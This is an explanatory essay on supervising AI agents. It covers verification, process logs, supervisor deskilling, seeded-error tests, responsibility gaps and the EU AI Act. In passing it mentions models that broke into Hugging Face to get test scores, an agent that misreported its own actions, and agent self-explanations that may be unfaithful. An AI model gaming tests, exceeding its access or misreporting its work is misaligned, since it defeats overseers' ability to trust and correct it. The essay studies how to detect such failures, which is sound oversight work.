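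Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced both a written proof and a Lean version. The group shows that the written proof sometimes makes stronger claims than the Lean code establishes. One lemma, for instance, needs four extra derivatives to control a certain quantity in the written proof but five in Lean. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The theorem stands, but a mathematician who borrows that lemma from the paper relies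 on a claim the computer did not check.

Companies can apply the same technique to software. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI is probably changing this. He also says AI took 11 days to finish a five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

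The wholesale company might therefore have its agent write a payment program and prove that the program never schedules more than the agreed price for the goods received. Such a proof would cover every invoice, including kinds that nobody thought to test. It wouldn't show that the warehouse counted the boxes correctly or that the supplier exists. It would also apply only to the fixed program, not to an agent that judges each invoice as it comes. If the company wrote the rule wrongly, the proof would show only that the program follows the wrong rule. The faulty billing program in the coding experiment, for example, would have satisfied a formal rule that left out refunds.

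### When a correct result is not enough

Each of these checks compares the result with some standard, so none of them detects a harm that the standard leaves out. Every payment on the schedule might be correct even though the agent sent some suppliers 40 emails each to settle the amounts. To find out, the manager would have to look beyond the schedule, for example by phoning ten suppliers a month and asking how the company has treated them.

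Other harms appear only after the manager has accepted the work. Suppose the agent disputes every small invoice discrepancy and recovers £2,000 a month. Each dispute is justified, and the monthly reports look excellent. Ten months later, when the annual contracts come up for renewal, several suppliers raise their prices or stop offering credit. By then the agent has handled another 40,000 invoices the same way. The manager could have noticed the problem earlier by tracking signs that tend to change first, such as how quickly suppliers answer queries and how many ask for payment in advance.

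People also can't tell from a result alone whether the agent obtained it lawfully and fairly. For example, no one could tell from the test scores of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face whether the models had used skill or theft. Similarly, a market report may contain accurate figures that the agent took from a competitor's confidential files.

Sometimes people are owed a certain procedure whatever the outcome. Suppose a city council invites bids for a contract and promises to judge them all by the same criteria. It receives 30 bids, but its AI agent reads only the five cheapest. The agent may still choose the best bid, but the council has broken its promise to the other 25 bidders. Reviewers would not discover this by re-examining the winning bid. They would need to know which bids the agent read.

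### Records and explanations

In these cases the supervisor needs a record of the process. It should contain at least:

- every action that affected something outside the agent, such as a message, a payment or a changed file, with its time and full content;
- every document and web page the agent opened, and every search that found nothing;
- every approval, refusal and blocked action, and what the agent did next;
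- the versions of the model, the mandate and the permissions in force at the time.

The software that carries out the agent's actions should write this record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. A company also has to keep the record long enough to investigate delayed harms, which for the wholesale company means at least until the next round of contracts.

Searches that found nothing are worth recording because an agent's mistake may come from something it failed to find. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see what information the agent had looked for and not found, and which alternatives it had passed over. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. The agent can list such assumptions itself, which will often be useful, but the supervisor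 can't rely on the list being complete.

Nobody has to read the whole record. If a manager worries that the agent is threatening suppliers, a clerk can search its letters for words such as "cancel" and "legal action", then read a random sample of the rest. The council could answer its question from a list of the files the agent opened, without understanding how the agent compared the bids.

An agent's own explanation cannot replace this record. A model generates an explanation much as it generates any other text, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on whether such explanations are faithful to the underlying process. An agent may also be mistaken about what it did. In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Similarly, a reader who saw only the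 written argument in ChatGPT's translation of the false proof would have been wrong about how the Lean proof worked.

Explanations are still useful as leads. Suppose the agent says it scheduled payment for 500 boxes because the warehouse had recorded 500. A clerk can check whether the warehouse did record 500 and whether the agent opened that record before scheduling the payment. If either didn't happen, the explanation is false. If both did, it may be true, but the agent might have scheduled the payment anyway because it recognised the supplier's name. To find out, the clerk can change the record to 480 in a test copy and have the agent process the invoice again, several times if its answers vary. If it still schedules payment for 500, the warehouse record was probably not the reason.

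## Keeping supervisors able to judge

All of these checks need someone who knows what a correct payment looks like. The clerks at the wholesale company learned this by processing invoices, which the agent now does. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the rest, including emergencies. But operators who only watch lose the practice they need to handle an emergency.

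### How supervising erodes the ability to supervise

The ability to judge fades in four steps:

1. People practise less. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. After long enough as a monitor, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
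2. They have a weaker picture of the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such picture. In the same way, a clerk who no longer handles invoices may not know that a supplier has started splitting its deliveries.
3. They miss cues. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
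4. They defer to the system. Mitchell and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming an opinion of their own.

People who defer get even less practice, so their skills decline further and they defer more. This loss of skill matters most when an operator has to take over, usually because something has gone wrong, since that takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

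Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse. The supervisor is often the user, who has to judge the work while wanting it finished. Many users also supervise work outside their own field, where they never had the skill. Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers may train models on signals such as users' approvals, and tired supervisors tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training could then produce more of these summaries, making errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this effect, but they sensibly advise developers to check approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

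### What studies of lost skill have found

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

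This doesn't show that the AI caused the fall. The number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found. The patients also differed between the periods, and adjusting for the recorded differences may not have been enough. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they had it. Lost skill could explain this if the AI only partly made up for it, but so could a change in the patients or the pace of work.

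A later study found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the clinics removed it. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

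Both studies could be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them after it had gone, so the effect may wear off. But the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, and people who pay little attention to a system are unlikely to become dependent on it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

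In programming, the evidence is mostly about skills that people fail to acquire. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment that Shen and Tamkin ran for Anthropic, in which professional software engineers learned a new library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with it, but they chose how to use it, so the less interested ones may have delegated more. The experiment tested new knowledge, so it cannot show whether experts forget what they already know.

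Evidence about people who supervise agents is thinner. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said that with AI they less often stepped through code to see what it did, felt less control over its design, and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. They said they found and fixed bugs about as often as before, so they may still be practising that skill, but the survey did not test their ability. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents found about as many silent defects as people who did not. This result is mildly reassuring about lost skill, but it also counts against the hope, which Mitchell and colleagues reject, that people will learn to oversee agents just by using them.

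### Which skills a supervisor has to keep

Some lost skills may not matter. The accounts manager has to know accounting, but can safely forget how to operate the software the clerks used before the agent. Claude Code users with no background in software did nearly as well as software engineers if they understood the task.

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view of people who control a system by giving it a goal. Such people need to anticipate the situations the system will meet, and to understand how it will turn the goal into actions. The second requirement sounds technical, but the example is a driver who enters a destination into a navigation system. The driver only has to know that the roads lead there and that the system follows basic traffic rules.

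This is right, but people often learn their field by doing the work. The accounts manager once matched invoices by hand, and so knows that suppliers sometimes bill for a full order after sending only part of it. Bainbridge argues that operators develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that people who get it in a classroom without practical exercises will not understand or remember much of it. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and Bainbridge warns that their successors could not be expected to have the same skills.

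A company can decide whether a skill matters by asking whether a supervisor without it would fail to notice an error or be unable to deal with one. In the accounts department, at least four skills matter by this standard:

- working out the right payment from the invoice, the order and the warehouse record;
- recognising an unusual case, such as a false invoice in a familiar supplier's name;
- predicting what the agent will do under a given instruction, including where it tends to fail;
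- processing urgent invoices by hand if the agent stops.

The last one does not require the department to keep its old capacity. At five minutes each, 4,000 invoices would take about 333 hours a month, which the company may no longer have the staff for. But someone should be able to pay the suppliers who cannot wait. Speed matters little, because a clerk who now takes eight minutes over an invoice instead of five can still judge whether the payment is right.

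### How newcomers learn to judge

A clerk who joins after the agent is introduced has no earlier skill to maintain. The Norwegian study suggests that people do not automatically learn that skill by working with AI. The less experienced doctors found more growths with the AI but were not significantly better once it was removed.

Much depends on how newcomers use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had it write text for them lost their gains without it. In other trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results but lowered later unaided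 performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose how to use the AI in all these comparisons, so their way of using it may not have caused the differences, but the results agree with what Shen and Tamkin found among engineers.

Good results with AI are weak evidence of what someone has learned. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Two days later, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall any line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. Students who forgot their code may still have understood the program, but they would have trouble answering for their work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had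 not. Judging them by their scores with AI would have overestimated how well they would do alone.

Employers should therefore test newcomers without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found patterns consistent with this advice. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to practise and the other to avoid practising, but tests that ban AI seem to show the difference. The wholesale company could have a new clerk process invoices by hand for the first few months, asking the agent for an explanation only after trying each difficult one. Before the clerk starts checking the agent's work, the manager could test the clerk without AI on 30 old invoices, including some that experienced clerks had got wrong.

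### Remedies and the evidence for them

Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues propose similar remedies, and the case for most of them rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

Regular manual work is the obvious way to keep supervisors able to judge. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. The simulator can be quite primitive if it only has to teach how the process behaves. The Polish study is a reason not to expect too much from such practice. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, but their detection rate without AI fell anyway. If the fall was real, frequent practice did not prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors seldom find out when they have overlooked an adenoma, so they got little feedback from the practice.

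An accounts department can provide that feedback cheaply. If five clerks shared the monthly random sample of 300 invoices, each would work out 60 payments in five hours, then compare them with the agent's and settle any disagreement from the documents. The company would get its estimate of the error rate, and the clerks would stay in practice. A random sample contains few unusual invoices, so the manager should add some difficult old ones but leave them out of the estimate.

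The same exercise makes clerks form their own view first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for approvals too, with the reviewer recording a decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's mistakes don't sway it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies in which the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but those studies do not show that deciding first would have protected the readers. Deciding first also takes time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. The company could require it only for large payments and changed bank details, where a clerk would phone the supplier before looking at the agent's proposal.

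Rotation can mean moving people between jobs or between work with and without AI. Bainbridge's half-hour limit supports moving people between jobs, because the moves break up long periods of watching, but a clerk who changes suppliers every week won't get to know any of them. The Polish centres in effect rotated their doctors between work with and without AI, so their results are evidence against relying on that kind of rotation alone.

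General training seems to help less. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Training on the known failures of a particular agent is more promising, because it gives people something specific to look for. For example, clerks who know that the agent sometimes pays twice for split deliveries can check for a second delivery note. Bainbridge points out that nobody can train people on undiscovered faults. However, trainers can have people practise diagnosing rare faults they have not seen before.

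Limits on supervisors' workload have somewhat better support. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers refused it less often late in a session, so shorter sessions would presumably have helped. But most testers approved the command even when fresh, so a company that only adds breaks will still have weak oversight.

### Measuring control

A company cannot assume that any of these remedies will work, so it has to measure whether its supervisors are in control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) propose three measures. Subjective control is how much people feel in control and how content they are afterwards with the decisions. Normative control is how closely the decisions follow an outside authority's guidelines, as judged by an expert. Moral control is how closely the decisions match the person's own values where the guidelines give no clear answer.

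They tried out the measures in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Twenty-one volunteers without medical training played a doctor who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Each volunteer did this alone and with each of three kinds of help: an agent that gave advice, an agent that took some of the patients, and an agent that decided for all the patients by following instructions it had received beforehand.

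People's sense of control did not differ significantly between the four arrangements, but their compliance with the guidelines did. Compliance was highest when the person and the agent divided the patients, and next highest when the agent gave advice. The agent with advance instructions did worse than both, and not significantly better than a volunteer working alone. The measure of moral control detected nothing, with scores close to zero throughout. Van den Bosch and colleagues think they should have observed people's choices in realistic situations instead of asking directly about their values.

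The arrangement most like delegation by goal thus did poorly, but it was a crude version. The agent got the person's values from a short questionnaire and applied a fixed scoring formula, and nobody could revise its instructions after seeing the results. The expert also judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left. The more useful finding is that people can feel equally in control even when the results differ, so the company learns very little if the accounts manager reports feeling in control of the agent.

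Compliance with the guidelines is better evidence, although Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a system may comply by coincidence. The company could ask its auditor to check a sample of payments against company policy. To measure moral control, the manager could decide ten difficult cases, such as which suppliers to pay first when cash is short, and compare the decisions with the agent's. Neither measure would show whether clerks notice the agent's mistakes.

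### A seeded-error test

The direct way to find out whether supervisors can still judge the work is to plant known errors and count how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries". Anthropic's dangerous command and the silent defects in the coding experiment were both canaries.

Suppose the wholesale company's Irish branch handles 2,000 ordinary invoices a month. Its clerks give each one a quick check, which the branch has assumed catches 60% of errors. Over two months, an auditor plants 40 faulty invoices among the 4,000, each with a payment the agent appears to have proposed. The clerks know about the test but not which invoices are in it, and the auditor removes any they miss before the branch pays them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. One planted error in every 100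 invoices is probably few enough to avoid this, especially if the auditor tells the clerks afterwards which errors were planted.

The clerks catch 26 of the 40, or 65%. With so few errors, luck plays a large part. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) = 0.65 ± 0.15

or about 50% to 80%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from about 50% to 78%. To halve its width, the auditor would need about 160 planted errors.

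Even this rough result is enough for some decisions. Suppose the agent makes errors on 1% of ordinary invoices, the average loss per error is €500, and instructions and checking cost €1.25 per invoice. Delegating an invoice then costs €3.75 if the clerks catch 50% of errors and €2.35 if they catch 78%, both well below the €6 it costs to do the work by hand. For large payments, suppose the agent makes an error on one in 1,000 and each error costs €200,000. The expected loss per payment is still €44 at a detection rate of 78%, compared with €40 by hand. If clerks are no better at checking large payments than ordinary ones, people should keep processing the large ones by hand.

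The test also gives a rough estimate of the real errors that got through. If the clerks caught 22 genuine errors in the same two months, and these were about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 34 in all (22/0.65). The clerks would have missed about 12, or anywhere from 6 to 22 given the interval.

The overall rate can hide a serious weakness, so the auditor should plant several kinds of error:

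| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or price | 10 | 10 |
| Duplicate invoice | 10 | 9 |
| Split delivery paid twice | 10 | 5 |
| False invoice in a real supplier's name | 10 | 2 |

The clerks caught 24 of the 30 ordinary slips (80%) but only two of the ten false invoices (20%). If, as before, 90% of the agent's real errors are slips costing €50 and 10% are false invoices costing €4,550, the expected loss per error is 0.9 × 0.2 × €50 + 0.1 × 0.8 × €4,550 = €373. This is more than twice the €175 calculated from the overall catch rate of 65%. Delegating an ordinary invoice then costs €4.98 instead of €3.00, which is still cheaper than doing it by hand, but most of the remaining loss comes from false invoices.

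The right fix depends on why the clerks missed the errors. If their screen does not show the warehouse record, training will not help them spot a split delivery, and the branch should change the screen. If they missed most of the errors late in the day, they need shorter sessions. If they had all the facts and plenty of time, they probably need practice by hand on that kind of case. The manager should be careful about using the results to rank individual clerks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure itself. A clerk who expects a penalty for each miss might refer every invoice to a colleague.

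After making a change, the auditor should repeat the test with new errors, but chance could explain a small improvement, such as a rise from 65% to 80% if the clerks caught 32 of the next 40. The branch can act on false invoices without waiting for certainty, because even allowing for luck, the clerks probably miss about half of them or more. It should give its bank a list of approved accounts, and have a clerk phone the supplier before adding an account. Until both are in place, it should stop giving the agent invoices with new bank details.

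## Who answers when the work goes wrong

Even supervisors who do well on such tests will eventually let a serious error through. Suppose the Irish branch ignores its own calculations and lets the agent handle large payments too. The agent schedules €200,000 for an invoice in a regular supplier's name, the accounts manager signs the payment run, and the money goes to a fraudster. The company still owes the real supplier €200,000. The manager could not have checked every line of the run. The IT team that installed the agent followed the instructions that came with it, and the developer had never heard of this supplier. All of them can say, with some justification, that they did not know what the agent was about to do.

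### The responsibility gap

In a responsibility gap, harm occurs but nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004) by looking at how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and so has control over it. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

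Matthias argues that this scheme fails for machines that learn while in use. In one example, a lift in an office tower adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The wait was also not a defect in the usual sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Society must therefore either do without such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

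An invoice agent may not learn between runs, but it chooses its method as it works, so no manual can list what it will do. Matthias's argument therefore applies to it fairly well. But the argument is about who is responsible at the moment of the harm, and the important decisions may have come earlier. Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Similarly, someone at the Irish branch decided to let the agent handle large payments.

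Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap out of four:

- The culpability gap. People do something wrong but have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented the result.
- The moral accountability gap. People cannot explain to one another what they did and why. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program, for example, may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
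- The public accountability gap. Officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. Some U.S. states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not say why it had made mistakes.
- The active responsibility gap. People who build or use AI do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A soldier may know the law but have too little training to use a new weapon lawfully, or be unable to resist pressure from superiors.

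These gaps also have causes other than learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harm through the actions of so many people that no one person was at fault. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in the technology.

Some philosophers think the culpability gap is real but harmless. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone involved took proper care, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller argue that it can accept the same from AI, provided that the risk is as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, while people disagree about what it means for AI. This reply is good for self-driving cars or new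 weapons but weaker for accounts departments, which knew long before AI that someone should phone a supplier before paying into a new account. The agent's opacity is a weak excuse if nobody at the branch made that call.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody is clearly at fault, people may look for a scapegoat, and the person closest to the accident is the easiest to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

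Elish gives the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. No indicator showed that someone had left valves in the wrong position two days before. The pipe that clogged that night had caused trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

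In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver deserved some of the blame. They also found that Uber had inadequate safety procedures and supervised its drivers poorly. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

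The accounts manager could easily end up in the same position, because the manager signed the payment run. If the company allowed ten minutes to review 2,000 payments, the manager had 0.3 seconds for each. Before blaming the manager, the company should use Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight to ask whether the manager was able to stop the payment, had the facts that would have shown it was wrong, and was in a fit state to use them.

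### Answering without being to blame

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the usual problem with AI is too many responsible people, rather than none. The argument depends on separating blame from answerability. If someone is answerable, others can justifiably demand that they explain what happened and give reasons for their conduct. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. This answerability is "strict" because it does not require fault.

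The central example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver took every precaution and is not to blame. But it would be callous for the driver to tell the parents, "It was bad luck and had nothing to do with me." The parents can demand that the driver acknowledge and explain what happened, and describe the precautions taken. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, they still have a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who fail to take their children to the beach as planned should take them the next day, or at least apologise. The lorry driver wanted to avoid hurting anyone, and answering to the family is part of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

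Someone who is strictly answerable for work owes an explanation when it goes wrong, however careful they were, but the care they took can clear them of all blame. This differs from strict liability in law, under which even careful people may have to pay or face punishment.

Baum and colleagues apply this to people who supervise AI agents. The role obliges supervisors to guard against certain harms, which they do by writing the mandate, inspecting the work and revising the mandate. When something goes wrong, the manager's responsibility therefore depends on whether the mandate covered what someone in that job ought to protect, and whether the inspections were in proportion to the risk. It doesn't depend on whether the manager foresaw this particular payment, because anyone who delegates thousands of decisions has given up that kind of foresight.

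Anyone whose interests the mandate was meant to protect can demand an answer, even if the manager cannot reconstruct what the agent did. The supplier could ask why its €200,000 is late. According to Baum and colleagues, the manager might reply in several ways. The manager could offer a justification, showing that the branch did nothing wrong, or an excuse, admitting that the mandate had a gap but explaining why nobody could have been expected to see it. The manager might also show that the harm lay outside the job, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies applies, the manager has to acknowledge the failure or apologise, and may be to blame.

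The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects this view. He holds that people answer for what reflects their judgment, and that they need an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they are doing. The blameless lorry driver had no such opportunity and has no policy to change. According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver could not respond at the moment of the accident, but could take precautions against accidents beforehand, and taking them was a response to the same reasons.

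This reply works for an accounts manager who has had months to improve the mandate. It works less well for someone who took over the job yesterday, or a clerk whose software has no settings to change. Neither had a chance to improve the mandate or adjust the software, so whoever put them in that position ought to give the explanation. Otherwise, strict answerability could become the moral crumple zone under a more respectable name, because in many offices the person who has to explain a loss is already half suspected of causing it.

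Kiener and Baum and colleagues have some protection against this, because they do not assume that one person's greater responsibility leaves less for the rest. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fits tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both fully answerable, although the one who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer and may be the right person to ask first. Someone who built a faulty backup system that never came into operation does not have to answer for the crash, because they did not cause it.

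When four people are all fully answerable, each can wait for the others to speak. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people should answer as a manageable problem of governance, which it is if someone settles the order beforehand. Kiener's *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm by AI simply by declaring that they take responsibility for it. A company could have one named person accept the duty to give suppliers a first answer within, say, five days. That person would then collect explanations from the others without taking on their blame.

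### Luck and paperwork

Two managers might leave the same rule out of their mandates, but only one receives a false invoice. It seems unfair that one must account for a €200,000 loss while the other is never questioned. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme only shifts the role of luck from how the agent happens to act to whether the mandate happens to cover the cases that come up. They argue that a supervisor is answerable for the agent's conduct however things turn out, and that luck affects only which replies the supervisor can give.

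That would treat the two managers alike only if somebody questions the lucky one. In practice, people demand explanations after a loss, and Kiener's condition requires a harm before anyone has to answer for it. The auditor can partly correct this by asking every manager each year about gaps in the mandate. If leaving out the rule was careless, it was equally careless in both cases, and the company should treat it that way even though only one manager lost money.

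The other objection is that oversight may exist only on paper. Baum and colleagues answer that supervisors do not fulfil their obligation by going through the motions, and that they are answerable whether or not the forms are complete, so a folder of signed inspection reports is not an adequate answer to the supplier. This is right in principle, but the supplier sees only the folder. Someone needs the authority to investigate whether anybody read the reports before signing them, and Baum and colleagues concede that their scheme cannot supply that authority, or the money and time to use it. The employer may also cause the problem, since a manager who has to sign 40 reports on a Friday afternoon will probably sign them without reading them.

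### One wrong payment

Baum and colleagues assign responsibility according to their four kinds of failure. The supervisor, who wrote the mandate, answers for specification failures. The provider of the system answers for translation and compliance failures, where a sound mandate does not reach the agent or does not bind it. Inspection failures are the supervisor's responsibility if the supervisor skipped or skimmed the inspection, and the provider's if the system's records were unreadable. If nothing failed and harm occurred anyway, the supervisor must still explain what happened, but no one is to blame.

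That analysis covers a single person supervising an agent and leaves out cases where several people or an institution share the supervision. Most companies share it, so the table extends the analysis to four parties: the manager, the employer, the IT team that deployed the agent and the company that developed it. Each row gives a different cause for the same €200,000 payment to the fraudster.

| Failure | What happened | Who explains it first | Who may be to blame |
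|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The mandate did not tell the agent to stop when bank details change | The manager | The manager, because the rule is standard practice; the employer, if it gave an untrained person the job |
| Translation | The manager added the rule on the 3rd, but the software was not due to load it until the 1st of the next month | The IT team | The IT team, if it knew about the delay and told nobody; the developer, if the software showed the rule as active |
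| Compliance | The agent had the rule, but took a forged letter about the new account as permission to go ahead | The developer | The developer, if its tests had revealed this weakness; the IT team, if it could have blocked unapproved accounts and did not |
| Inspection | The agent had paid €900 into the same account a month earlier, and nobody read the report that showed it | The manager | The manager, if there was time to read it; the employer, if there was not; the developer, if the report was unreadable |
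| None | A clerk phoned the supplier's number on file, and a fraudster who had taken over the line confirmed the account | The manager | Nobody at the four, if the precautions were reasonable |

Real losses usually have more than one cause. Suppose the agent believed the forged letter, the bank had no list of approved accounts, and the manager signed the run without noticing the new account. The developer has to explain how its agent treats letters that ask for an exception. The IT team has to explain why it relied on the agent to obey a rule that the bank could have enforced. The manager has to explain missing the new account. The employer has to explain why it let an agent handle large payments after a test in which clerks caught only two of ten false invoices.

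The employer's decision looks the worst of these, because it had evidence of the danger and plenty of time to think. The manager seems less at fault. If the screen did not show that the account was new, the manager could hardly have noticed, and a reprimand would make the manager a crumple zone. But if the screen marked new accounts in red, the manager shares the blame, even though the agent made the original mistake.

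None of this decides who bears the loss. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on contracts and the law.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight most closely for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

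The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, decide not to use it or to override it, and stop the system safely. For an agent, Baum and colleagues interpret "unexpected performance" as something that shows in the pattern of many actions, not in a single one.

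Article 26 concerns deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow its instructions for use, and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, retain the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system on them at work. Six months may be too short to investigate delayed harms.

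Both Articles place their duties on organisations. The Act does not fine individual overseers for missing an error, which gives them some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, although their employers could still discipline them. If an overseer lacks the authority to stop a system, that is evidence that the deployer has broken the law.

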